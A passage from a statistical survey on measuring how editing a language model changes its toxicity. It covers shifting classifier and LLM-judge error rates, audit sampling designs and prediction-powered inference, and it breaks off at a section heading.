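Dividing a difference by a positive number cannot change its sign, and it barely changes the result's statistical significance because the standard error grows by about the same factor as the difference. With the 500 labels described above, the 95% interval for the false fall of 5.1 points would run from 4.0 to 6.2, so an analyst would report a precise, bias-corrected improvement for an edit that did nothing.

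Fiedler observed the same failure with real models. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic subjects. Two others, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key provided the true labels. Fiedler measured each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to a third of the questions, then applied them to both models' scores on the rest. This imitates a team that has labels for its current model but none for a possible replacement.

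The figures are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject | Judge | True difference | Judge's raw scores | Corrected with Qwen's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
| Law | Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 |
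| Law | Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 |

In all eight rows, the corrected figure is further from the truth than the raw one. In biology, Mistral Large marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct but only 75% of Gemma 3's, so the raw scores put Gemma 3, the better model, 12.7 points behind. Dividing that gap by the judge's J on Qwen's answers, 0.38, gave an interval of −49.3 to −19.4, far from the true difference of +4.8. In law, the same judge's raw comparison was almost exactly right because its errors on the two models happened to cancel, and the correction made it less accurate.

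Fiedler shows that any method that assumes equal error rates must divide the measured difference by J to recover the true difference. If the rates in fact differ, dividing by J also magnifies the resulting distortion, so another formula based on the same assumption would not help.

Fiedler proposes checking J for each model and the difference in J between the models, each with a confidence interval, before trusting a corrected comparison. Both checks clearly indicated a problem in biology, where Mistral Large's J was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and the interval for the difference excluded zero. In mathematics, J was moderate or better for both models (0.40 to 0.67) and the intervals for the difference included zero, yet both corrected comparisons showed a clear deficit for Gemma 3 where almost none existed. Fiedler therefore treats the checks as warning signals, and passing them doesn't justify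 reusing the error rates.

For toxicity, the difference in J is an even weaker check, because sensitivity and specificity can shift in opposite directions. Suppose 10% of outputs are toxic both before and after an edit, but the edit lowers the classifier's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.78 and raises its specificity from 0.98 to 1. J is 0.78 for both models, but the measured toxic share falls from 9.8% to 7.8%. Correcting both shares with the original model's error rates increases this false fall from 2.0 points to 2.6. A team should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and check specificity most closely when toxicity is rare.

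### Errors that depend on the prompt and errors that depend on the model

A finer version of reuse can work when an evaluator's error rates differ between two models only because the models fail on different prompts.

The earlier example had prompts that draw slurs and prompts that draw veiled insults. If there are 500 prompts of each type and the edited model gives 20 toxic replies to each type, its true toxic share is 4%. With a specificity of 0.98 throughout, correcting the edited model's score with the classifier's overall sensitivity on the original model, 0.78, gives 3.1%. Correcting each prompt type with its own sensitivity, 0.90 for slurs and 0.30 for veiled insults, gives 20 toxic replies for each type, which adds up to the correct 4%.

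Lee and colleagues suggest a similar refinement, such as using separate error rates for short and long responses. This requires a feature that the analyst can observe without reading the outputs, such as the prompt or the length, but not whether an insult is open or veiled. The corrected estimate can also be noisy. On the veiled-insult prompts, the classifier's J is only 0.28, so the correction multiplies sampling error by 3.6.

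In the study of software agents, Li tested whether error that depends on the task rather than the agent is the main problem in practice. The main dataset contains 35 public submissions of one coding agent, each run with a different language model or configuration, on 250 real software issues. Three judges (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol) read each proposed code change and decided whether it resolved the issue. The reference labels came from the software's own tests. Before collecting the judges' verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of an older and a newer version, which gives 60 comparisons across the three judges.

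Li detected a distortion from unequal error rates in 32 of the 60 comparisons. Simulated judges whose errors depended only on the task and the outcome produced such a distortion in about 1% of comparisons. Li estimated that the error specific to the agents averaged 6.4 points, while the error from a different mix of tasks averaged 3.5, so correcting each task separately would have left most of the error in place.

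Li then corrected each newer version's score with the judge's error rates on the older version, as a team short on time would, and calls this transported calibration. The correction raised the average error of the comparisons from 3.8 points to 19.5 and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. In 35% of them, it produced a success rate below 0% or above 100%, which Li set to 0% or 100%, respectively.

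The correction did so much damage for two reasons. First, the judges were weak on these pairs (J was typically between 0.19 and 0.38), so the correction multiplied distortions by roughly three to five. Second, the distortion usually exaggerated the newer version's advantage, while ordinary shrinkage understated it. The two partly cancelled in the raw scores, but the correction removed only the shrinkage. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts before the end, but on the cases it completed, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

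Some of the increase would have occurred without any agent-specific error, because dividing by a small J also magnifies chance variation. In simulations with judges whose errors depended only on the task and the outcome, transported calibration multiplied the error by 1.7 on average. In the real data the factor was 5.2, higher than in any of the 200 simulations.

Judges were more likely to accept code that failed the tests if it came from a more capable agent, even among attempts at the same issue. Some of these failures may be errors in the tests. A separate language model, shown the maintainers' own solution, disputed the test result for 23% of the failing code that most judges had accepted, but it did not do so more often for stronger agents.

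Li found that applying one agent's calibration to another did less damage in a dataset where human experts supplied the reference labels. Across four web-browsing agents and 15 automatic evaluators, it raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points and made 58% of comparisons worse. For two customer-service agents, it made all 16 comparisons worse. Among the customer-service agents, one judge preferred the agent that scored lower on the reference labels, partly because the judge penalised the better agent for a habit that broke the written policy but did not affect the reference label. A toxicity classifier that reacts to profanity or dialect could make the same kind of error if human raters ignore those features and an edit changes how often they occur.

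### The cost of measuring each arm separately

An alternative is to measure the error rates separately in each arm and correct each score with that arm's rates. This correction is valid whatever the edit did, but it can be very imprecise. In Fiedler's biology comparison with Mistral Large, it changed the estimate from −33.0 points to −0.2, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8.

Crayton encountered the same trade-off in the study of answers about invented films, cities and scientists, where the overall F1 was high even though false-positive rates varied widely. Crayton compared how often the models made unsupported claims after different follow-up prompts, using 300 combinations of model and question.

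One prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, while a neutral one asked it to reconsider. The confident prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points as measured by the automatic scorer, but by 2.3 points (interval −3.2 to +7.8) as measured by the reference rater. The scorer therefore overestimated the effect by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). This is stronger evidence of a distorted comparison than the spread of false-positive rates, which could have been due to chance.

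For a stronger prompt, which also insisted that the invented thing existed, Crayton tried the Rogan–Gladen correction with separate error rates for each condition, estimated from 48 answers each.

| Method | Effect of the stronger prompt | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scorer | +11.3 points | |
| Corrected with each condition's own error rates | +3.2 points | −14.6 to +19.7 |
| Reference rater | +7.0 points | +2.1 to +11.8 |

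If Crayton had reused the neutral condition's error rates for both prompts, the estimate would have been 11.3/0.96 = 11.8 points. Because J is so close to 1, reusing the rates adds little error, but it does not remove the distortion. The reference rater was a language model, Mistral Large 3. The estimated effect of the first prompt was also 2.3 points with a second language model as the rater, but no person checked either model's ratings, and two language models may make the same mistakes.

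Checking whether the error rates have changed can require much of the labeling that reuse is meant to avoid. In the running example, if 5% of the edited model's outputs are toxic, an unnoticed shift of 0.8 points in specificity moves the corrected share by about one point. Measuring the edited model's specificity to within 0.8 points takes labels for nearly 1,200 of its harmless outputs. A random sample large enough to contain them would estimate the toxic share directly, to within about 1.2 points, without a classifier. Fiedler likewise concedes that part of the promised saving cannot be achieved, because the check needs labels from every model.

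### How far these findings apply to toxicity

None of these three studies examined a detoxified model. Their evaluators checked for sound reasoning, working code and unsupported claims. The algebra applies to any yes-or-no label, but the size of the distortions in these studies can't be assumed to apply to toxicity labels.

The damage is probably smaller for toxicity. The factor 1/J is only 1.3 for a classifier with a J of 0.78, compared with three to five for Li's judges. Li and Fiedler also compared models that were close in quality, where a small distortion can outweigh the true difference. The same distortion would matter much less for an edit that cuts toxicity from 50% to 5%.

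Other differences point the opposite way. Neither study reports that anyone optimised the models against the judges that scored them, whereas developers often use a toxicity classifier to build or tune an edit. In the extreme case, the filter described earlier, this reduces the classifier's J from 0.78 to zero. Toxic outputs are also much rarer than wrong answers, so a change of one or two percentage points in specificity can be as large as the effect under study.

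Li found that stronger agents fail more convincingly. Similarly, the toxic outputs that survive a stronger edit could plausibly be harder to recognise, but the human ratings published so far include too few toxic outputs from edited models to test this.

### When the evaluator changes instead

Reuse can also fail when the model stays the same but the evaluator changes, as has happened with Perspective. Suppose an older version of a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, and a newer version has 0.70 and 0.99. If 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, the older version flags 9.8% of them all and the newer one 7.9%. A paper that took the original model's rate from an earlier publication and measured the edited model with the newer version would report a 19% reduction even if the edit had no effect.

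Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the size of the problem by rescoring old texts with Perspective. They did the rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts mentioned earlier, which cut the number of toxic prompts by nearly half. They also rescored the outputs of all 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time and keeps the scores of the old ones. The benchmark was only about six months old, but the toxic shares of 13 models had changed, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd although its outputs were the same.

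Detoxification research was affected too. The paper introducing a method called UDDIA took rival methods' scores from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's published outputs a few months later, its expected maximum toxicity (the highest score among 25 continuations, averaged over prompts) fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The rivals' scores changed by different amounts. When the same version of the classifier scored every output, UDDIA did less well against the other methods than its paper had reported.

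Correcting for a change in the classifier takes much less work than correcting for a change in the language model, because human labels belong to the texts and remain usable when the classifier changes. A team can run the new classifier on the outputs that people have already labelled, recalculate its sensitivity and specificity, and rescore both arms without collecting new ratings. A new language model produces new texts, which people would still have to label.

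Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that authors publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and that benchmarks rescore a fixed control set whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the evaluator has changed and the older results need rescoring. Li points out that because the control texts never change, they cannot reveal errors that the evaluator makes only on a new model's outputs. Stable control scores therefore don't rule out any of the distortions described above.

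The same precaution applies to language-model judges. Li resent 100 earlier code changes to the three judges with identical instructions, and 86 to 91 of each judge's verdicts matched the originals. Li could not tell how much of the disagreement came from ordinary randomness and how much from changes by the providers.

Researchers won't be able to rescore texts with Perspective once Jigsaw closes the service. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare a successor with Perspective on those texts, but the archive won't include scores for the outputs of future models. A team that has old Perspective scores for its original model will need to either rescore the outputs of both the original and edited models before the service closes, or keep the original outputs and score both sets with another evaluator.

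## Which outputs should people audit, and how many?

Editing a language model can change a classifier's error rates on its outputs, so people have to read outputs from both the original and edited models to measure the edit's effect. They can rarely read them all. The outputs they choose determine which quantities the audit can estimate, and the number they read determines how precise the estimates are.

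### Drawing the audit from the study itself

Epidemiologists distinguish internal validation samples, which come from the study's own participants, from external ones, which come from other people. Goldstein and colleagues accept an external sample only if it is exchangeable with the study's data, which roughly means that the same error rates apply to both. *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes* also treats the transfer of error rates as a larger concern for external samples than for random internal ones. When researchers compare an original model with an edited one, labelled outputs from the original model are an internal sample for that model but an external sample for the edited one.

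A random sample from each arm avoids the problem, because chance alone decides which outputs people read. The samples must also stay separate in the analysis. *Common misconceptions about validation studies* (2020) stresses that the validity of the estimated error rates depends on whether researchers validate each exposure group separately, and in a model comparison the "exposure" is the edit. In the running example, the edited model is no less toxic, but the classifier's sensitivity drops from 0.80 to 0.40. A team that pooled its audits would estimate a sensitivity of 0.60 for both arms, and correcting the scores with that estimate would increase the false fall in toxicity from 4.0 points to 6.9.

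A large audit of one arm can't make up for a small audit of the other. In the night-work study that Burstyn and Luta reanalysed, researchers had checked payroll records for 1,800 women without breast cancer but only 225 with it. The corrected odds ratio has an interval of 0.88 to 1.27 if the error rates are treated as exact, but this widened to 0.30 to 1.71 when Burstyn and Luta allowed for uncertainty in those rates. They estimated the true share of night workers at 12% to 18% among the controls but 5% to 22% among the patients, so checking more controls would have helped little.

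### Why flagged outputs are not enough

People may want to audit only the outputs the classifier flagged, because most of the toxic text seems to be among them. The table shows what such an audit would find in the running example, with 10,000 outputs per model.

| | Flagged | Toxic among flagged | Unflagged | Toxic among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 980 | 800 (82%) | 9,020 | 200 (2.2%) |
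| Edited: no less toxic, sensitivity halved | 580 | 400 (69%) | 9,420 | 600 (6.4%) |
| Edited: half as toxic, same error rates | 590 | 400 (68%) | 9,410 | 100 (1.1%) |

If people read only flagged outputs, they would confirm about 400 toxic ones for either edited model, compared with 800 for the original, and conclude that both edits had halved toxicity, when only one had. The predictive values of 69% and 68% are also too close to distinguish the two edited models, so people have to read unflagged outputs too.

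In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) simulated a moderation system that removed any comment containing a keyword from a short list. From a collection of 1.7 million real comments, it removed 57,000, of which 58% were toxic. Its overall accuracy was nearly 95%, but it caught only a third of the toxic comments. An audit of the removed comments alone could not have shown that it missed the rest.

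Medical researchers neglect unflagged cases too. In *Validation of algorithms in studies based on routinely collected health data*, Ehrenstein, Hellfritzsch and colleagues explain that studies report specificity less often than sensitivity or positive predictive value because identifying a representative group of people without the condition takes a lot of work.

### How many outputs one audited output represents

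An audit can include more flagged outputs than a random sample would, provided the analysis weights each audited output by 1 divided by its probability of selection. Suppose people read 100 of the edited model's 580 flagged outputs and 100 of its 9,420 unflagged ones. Each flagged output they read then counts as 5.8 outputs, and each unflagged one as about 94.

If the raters find 69 toxic outputs among the 100 flagged ones and 6 among the 100 unflagged ones, the estimated total is 69 × 5.8 + 6 × 94.2 = 965, or 9.7% of all outputs, close to the true 10%. Without weights, the estimate would be 75 out of 200, or 37.5%. The weighted estimate is still fragile, because one more toxic output among the unflagged ones would raise it by almost a percentage point.

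Wei and colleagues write the same calculation for any number of groups, or strata:

estimated toxic share = sum over strata of (N_h / N) × (toxic share found in stratum h),

where N_h is the number of outputs in the stratum and N is the total. A poor classifier makes the strata less useful and the estimate less precise, but it does not bias the estimate, because people decide which outputs are toxic.

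Ignoring the weights also distorts the classifier's error rates, which epidemiologists call verification bias. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with an invented algorithm that searches medical records for a disease. The algorithm flags 100 of 1,100 patients, and reviewers check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged records. They find the disease in 49 of the flagged patients and 3 of the unflagged ones, so the algorithm's sensitivity appears to be 49/52, or 0.94. But the reviewers checked half of the flagged records and only one in 20 of the unflagged records, so the 49 patients represent 98 and the 3 represent 60. The corrected sensitivity is 98/158, or 0.62.

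Bhasin and colleagues give this corrected sensitivity an interval of 0.55 to 0.68, which is too narrow for an estimate that depends on three missed patients. Their own interval for the share of unflagged patients who are ill runs from about 2% to 16%, which allows a sensitivity from roughly 0.4 to 0.8.

In the running example, verification bias would hide most of the drop in the classifier's sensitivity. If people read 250 flagged and 250 unflagged outputs from each model and ignored the sampling weights, they would estimate that sensitivity fell from 0.97 to 0.92, when it actually fell from 0.80 to 0.40. Positive predictive value doesn't need this weighting, because it is calculated only from flagged outputs.

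Other studies confirm that the analysis must account for how the sample was chosen. *Risk functions with outcome measurement error* simulated a validation sample that deliberately included more high-risk people. Analysing that sample alone and without correction overstated the risk by about 15 percentage points, even when every outcome was measured perfectly. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* found that a standard correction for a continuous measurement worked with random samples but could be biased when researchers chose people by stratum or from the extremes.

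### How many outputs a random sample needs

If people read n outputs from each arm, chosen at random and independently, the 95% interval for the difference in toxic shares extends on either side by

1.96 × √[(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) / n],

where p₀ and p₁ are the toxic shares of the original and edited models. With 10% toxicity in both arms, 500 audits per arm give an interval of about ±3.7 points. Narrowing this to ±1 point takes about 6,900 audits per arm, because halving the width of an interval requires four times as many labels.

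When toxicity is rare, the interval is narrower in percentage points but wider relative to the effect. For an edit that cuts toxicity from 2% to 1%, a margin of ±0.5 points takes about 4,500 audits per arm. Wei and colleagues calculate how many random audits are needed to estimate a single model's toxic share to within a given fraction of its value:

| True share | Within 20% of the share | Within 10% of the share |
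|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 |
| 5.9% | 1,532 | 6,127 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 |

Sensitivity is even harder to estimate from a random sample, because only the toxic outputs can be used to measure it. Bhasin and colleagues point out that a random sample of 500 patients contains only about 10 with a disease that affects 2% of people. Even if the algorithm finds 9 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.60 to nearly 1.

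A smaller audit can still reveal a serious problem. In the running example, 6.4% of the edited model's unflagged outputs are toxic, compared with 2.2% of the original's. Reading about 370 unflagged outputs from each model gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference, but the estimate of the overall effect would be imprecise.

### Using the classifier to choose what people read

Lotspeich, Amorim and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification*, compare ways of choosing which medical records to check. All are two-phase designs, in which researchers first collect cheap, error-prone labels for everyone and then obtain accurate labels for a subset. Translated to language models, the designs are:

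- **Simple random sampling.** Every output has the same chance of selection. This requires only a list of the outputs.
- **Balanced on the classifier's label.** People read equal numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs, so the classifier must first label every output.
- **Balanced on label and arm.** People read equal numbers from four groups: flagged and unflagged outputs from each model.
- **Optimal allocation.** A search over possible sample sizes for the four groups finds the combination that gives the most precise estimate. It requires error rates and toxic shares that nobody knows before the audit.
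- **Optimal allocation in two waves.** People read half the sample under the design balanced on label and arm. The results supply estimates of the unknown quantities, and the search then allocates the second half.

Lotspeich and colleagues simulated audits of 400 records out of 10,000 and used each audit to estimate a log odds ratio. The table shows one setting that resembles the running example. In this setting, the outcome affects about 10% of people, and the label has a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.9.

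| Design | Standard error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 0.516 | −19% |
| Balanced on label | 0.347 | −9% |
| Balanced on label and exposure | 0.254 | −4% |
| Optimal in two waves | 0.214 | −3% |

In this setting, a random sample would need nearly six times as many audits to match the two-wave design's precision. Across all settings, the two-wave design reduced variance by up to 83% compared with random sampling, 74% compared with balancing on the label, and 43% compared with balancing on label and exposure. The gains were smallest when the label was least accurate, because it was then less useful for choosing which records to check. Adding a third wave brought almost no further improvement.

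The two-wave design's advantage over the balanced designs was smaller in real data. Lotspeich and colleagues tested audits of 200 patients' records, drawn from 2,012 at an HIV clinic that staff had already checked. The two-wave design had 86% lower variance than random sampling but only 13% or 14% lower variance than the balanced designs. In 118 of 1,000 trials, random sampling found so few events or exposures that the analysis failed or gave unstable results.

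These results don't carry over directly to a difference in toxic shares. In the main simulations, the exposure was also rare and misclassified, whereas a developer knows which model wrote each output and can generate equal numbers from both. The best allocation also depends on the quantity being estimated. For a difference in shares, the number of audits in each stratum within an arm should be proportional to N_h × σ_h, where N_h is the number of outputs in stratum h and σ_h is the standard deviation of their true labels. True labels vary less among unflagged outputs than among flagged ones, but there are so many more unflagged outputs that they should still receive most of the audits.

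The next table applies this rule to the running example with the less sensitive classifier. Each design uses 500 audits per arm.

| Design | Original: flagged / unflagged | Edited: flagged / unflagged | 95% interval for the difference | Toxic outputs that raters read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 49 / 451 | 29 / 471 | ±3.7 points | 100 |
| Balanced on label and arm | 250 / 250 | 250 / 250 | ±3.4 points | 400 |
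| Two waves | 125 / 375 | 125 / 375 | ±2.9 points | 220 |
| Optimal | 111 / 389 | 52 / 448 | ±2.8 points | 165 |

Balancing exposes raters to four times as many toxic outputs as random sampling but barely narrows the interval. In the two-wave design, the first wave already includes more flagged outputs than the edited arm needs, so the second wave contains only unflagged ones. The result is close to optimal. If the classifier has labelled a much larger pool of outputs, the optimal design needs about 3,700 audits per arm for an interval of ±1 point, compared with 6,900 for random sampling.

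The interval for the random sample uses only the human labels. If the analysis also uses the classifier's labels for the outputs nobody read, the same sample gives ±2.9 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using the classifier's labels, whether to choose the sample or to analyse it.

This helps explain why published estimates of the savings from stratification differ so much. Wei and colleagues compared stratified samples with random samples that ignored the classifier. The best designs needed as few as half the labels that random sampling did, while the worst did no better than random sampling. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) instead used the automatic ratings in every analysis and varied only how often people checked different types of item. Stratification then saved at most 12.9% of the human reviews, and often about 2%.

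Wei and colleagues divided outputs into several score ranges, or strata, rather than splitting them at a single threshold. They recommend putting equal numbers of outputs in each stratum and auditing a small pilot sample from each to estimate how many more audits that stratum needs. If a pilot of 50 finds nothing toxic, the formula for allocating audits would assign that stratum no more, so they add one imaginary toxic and one imaginary harmless output to each stratum's results. Using too many strata wastes labels on the pilot.

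In a test on personal attacks in six Reddit communities, this approach reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%, using a classifier trained on comments from a seventh community. This suggests that a classifier can still guide an audit of text unlike its training data, including an edited model's output.

### Planning for a less accurate classifier

Kim gives a formula for the number of human reviews needed when the analysis also uses automatic ratings. Let n* be the number needed without them, N the number of outputs with automatic ratings, and R² the share of the variation in human ratings that the automatic ones predict. Rearranged, the formula is

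human reviews = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²).

As N grows, the number of human reviews needed falls towards n*(1 − R²), so even unlimited automatic ratings cannot fully replace people unless they predict human ratings perfectly. For n* = 200 and R² = 0.70, Kim calculates that 2,000 automatic ratings reduce the number of human reviews needed to 65.

The formula requires an estimate of R² from a pilot study, which should include both models because their R² values can differ. In the running example, R² is 0.62 for the original model but 0.24 for the edited one with halved sensitivity. To match the precision of 500 random audits per arm, a team with 10,000 automatic labels for each model would need about 200 reviews for the original and 390 for the edited model. If the team used the original model's R² and reviewed only 200 of the edited model's outputs, its estimate would still be valid, but the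 interval for that arm would be about 40% wider than planned.

### When extreme weights undo the gain

People who audit mostly outputs that are likely to be toxic will find more toxicity, but their estimate of the model's toxic share can be less precise. Suppose they read 450 flagged and 50 unflagged outputs from the edited model. They would find about 313 toxic outputs, compared with 50 in a random sample of the same size. But each unflagged output they read stands for 188 others, so the interval for the toxic share is ±6.4 points instead of the random sample's ±2.6.

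A common measure of this loss is the statistician Leslie Kish's effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. People read 500 outputs in this audit, but the effective sample size is 56.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem at Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. To measure how often users see content that breaks the site's rules, they sample items with probability proportional to views multiplied by a risk score raised to a power, and weight the results accordingly. They add a small constant to the score to keep every item's chance of selection above zero.

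In a simulation with 10,000 labels and violations in about 0.5% of items, they tried several powers:

| Power of the score | Violating share of the sample | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (score ignored) | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 20% | about 1.6 |

Using the score itself (the first power) narrowed the interval by 46%. With the fourth power, a fifth of the sampled items broke the rules, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the first power because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the lowest power that finds enough violations. When they made the score less accurate, as an edit might do to a toxicity classifier, the estimates remained essentially unbiased, but the intervals widened by 27% to 63%.

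### Pairing outputs by prompt

Both models answer the same prompts, so people can audit the two outputs for each selected prompt. If some prompts tend to draw toxic text from either model, much of the variation between prompts then cancels. For n pairs, the variance of the difference is

[b + c − (b − c)²] / n,

where b is the share of prompts for which only the original model's output is toxic, and c the share for which only the edited model's is.

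Suppose each model produces toxic text 80% of the time on an eighth of the prompts and never on the rest. Both models are still toxic on 10% of outputs, but their toxic outputs coincide on 8% of prompts, so b and c are each 2%. With 500 pairs, the interval shrinks from ±3.7 points to ±1.8, and reaching ±1 point takes about 1,500 pairs instead of 6,900 audits per arm. Pairing doesn't change the interval if the toxic outputs coincide only by chance, and it widens the interval slightly if an edit moves toxicity to entirely different prompts.

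A team can combine pairing with stratification by sorting prompts into four groups according to which outputs the classifier flags: both, only the original model's, only the edited model's, or neither. It then samples prompts from each group and has people read both outputs. Several continuations of one prompt aren't independent, so the analysis should treat the prompt as the unit.

### Running the audit

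Before it sees any human labels, a team should write down its sampling rule, including the strata, the sample sizes and when the audit will end. Otherwise it can keep auditing until the result looks favourable. The team can still audit a second wave if it decides in advance how the first wave will determine the second. It should also record every output's probability of selection, because Kim's method is valid only when the investigators set those probabilities and therefore know them.

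If raters skip the most upsetting or ambiguous outputs, the remaining labels no longer represent even a well-chosen sample. Lotspeich and colleagues warn of a similar problem when auditors cannot find a patient's records, because the missing records may differ from the rest. A team should report how many outputs went unlabelled and calculate the result twice, once counting them all as toxic and once counting them all as harmless.

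Developers should not use the audited prompts to build or tune the edit. Suppose an audit of 500 prompts finds 50 toxic outputs, and the developers then fix the model's behaviour on only those 50 prompts. A second audit of the same 500 would find no toxicity, but the model would still be toxic on 9.5% of the full set of 10,000. It is safest to set aside a random group of prompts, along with any close variants, before development begins. Once developers have studied the results in detail, the next audit needs new prompts.

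Each new edit needs its own audit, but a team can reuse its labels for the original model's outputs if the prompts and labelling standards stay the same. If the team has already audited 5,000 random outputs from the original model, auditing 500 from each edited model would estimate the difference in toxicity to within ±2.8 points (95% interval) when about 10% of each model's outputs are toxic. If the team audits several edits and picks the one with the lowest toxic share, it should audit that one again on new prompts, because the lowest of several noisy estimates is probably too low.

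The design of an audit also determines how much harmful text people have to read. In the running example, raters read about 400 toxic outputs under the balanced design, which makes 1,200 readings if three people label each output. The optimal design requires fewer than half as many and gives a narrower interval. Welbl and colleagues limited the share of high-scoring outputs to reduce raters' exposure to harmful text. At Pinterest, a language model labels most of the content, and trained professionals with access to wellness safeguards check a subsample.

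## How are audit labels combined with classifier scores?

The simplest valid way to estimate an edit's effect is to have people audit a random sample of outputs from each arm and compare the shares they label toxic, without using the classifier. In the running example, auditing 500 outputs per arm gave an interval of ±3.7 points. The classifier's labels on thousands of unaudited outputs can narrow that interval without bringing back the classifier's bias, but the gain is often small, and it shrinks as an edit makes toxicity rarer.

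### Correcting the classifier's total

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to combine a few trusted labels with many automatic ones. For the toxic share of one model, prediction-powered inference (PPI) reduces to

estimated toxic share = classifier's flagged share + audit mean of (human label − classifier label).

A label is 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless, so the term in brackets is 1 when the classifier misses a toxic output, −1 when it raises a false alarm and 0 when it is correct. The table applies the formula to the running example, using the expected error counts for an audit of 500 random outputs.

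| | Flagged share | Missed in audit | False alarms in audit | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.8% | 10 | 9 | +0.2 points | 10.0% |
| Edited: no less toxic, sensitivity halved | 5.8% | 30 | 9 | +4.2 points | 10.0% |

The classifier's scores show a fall of 4.0 points, and the corrected estimates show none.

The method needs no assumption about the classifier's error rates. In a random audit, the classifier flags on average the same share of outputs as it does overall, so the two flagged shares cancel and leave the average human label. Sensitivity and specificity don't appear in the formula, so they can differ between the two arms. The correction is the signed error, measured separately for each model, with its sign reversed.

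Combining audit labels with classifier scores also requires that the audited outputs come from the same distribution as the rest and that the classifier be independent of those labels. If a team used them to retrain the classifier or choose its threshold, the classifier's errors would look smaller in the audit than elsewhere.

The classifier's labels help because they can show that the audit sample is unrepresentative. Suppose the audit of the edited model includes 24 toxic outputs that the classifier flagged, when 20 would be typical. The human labels alone then give 54 toxic outputs in 500, or 10.8%. But the classifier flagged 6.6% of the audited outputs and only 5.8% of all outputs, so the audit sample contains too many flagged ones. PPI still gives 5.8 + 4.2 = 10.0%. If the sample instead contained too many toxic outputs that the classifier misses, the classifier's labels would not reveal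 it, and the PPI estimate would be off by as much as the estimate from human labels alone.

With n audited and N unaudited outputs, the 95% interval for one model is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √[variance of (human label − classifier label) / n + variance of classifier label / N].

When N is large, the first term dominates. PPI therefore improves on human labels alone only if the differences between the two labels vary less than the human labels do. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for a mean, which they call the difference estimator.

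### Tuning for a poor classifier

PPI can give a wider confidence interval than the human labels alone. Suppose an edit reduces toxicity to 1% of outputs, while the classifier's sensitivity stays at 0.80 and its specificity at 0.98. Most of the outputs the classifier flags are then harmless, and these false positives add noise to PPI's correction. With 500 audited and 9,500 unaudited outputs, the interval for the edited model's toxicity rate is about ±0.9 percentage points using human labels alone and ±1.3 using PPI.

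Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by adding a weight, λ:

estimated toxic share = toxic share in audit + λ × (flagged share outside audit − flagged share in audit).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The bracketed term has an expected value of zero, so any λ fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate. PPI++ uses the data to estimate the λ that gives the narrowest interval. In the example with 1% toxicity, λ is about 0.27 and the interval shrinks to just under ±0.8 points.

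If unaudited outputs are plentiful, the best λ is the toxic share among flagged outputs minus the toxic share among unflagged ones. In the running example, this is 0.816 − 0.022 = 0.79 for the original model and 0.690 − 0.064 = 0.63 for the edited model, where the classifier's sensitivity is halved. A team should therefore tune λ separately in each arm. If the classifier does no better than chance, the best λ is 0.

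Yes-or-no labels allow an equivalent calculation without λ. Of the edited model's 500 audited outputs, the classifier flagged 29, of which 20 were toxic, and left 471 unflagged, of which 30 were toxic. Weighting the toxic share of each group by the classifier's overall flagged and unflagged rates gives 0.058 × 20/29 + 0.942 × 30/471 = 10.0%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimator and optimally tuned PPI++ are equally precise in large samples, and that no other standard estimator using the same labels is more precise.

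### Why not correct each arm with its own error rates?

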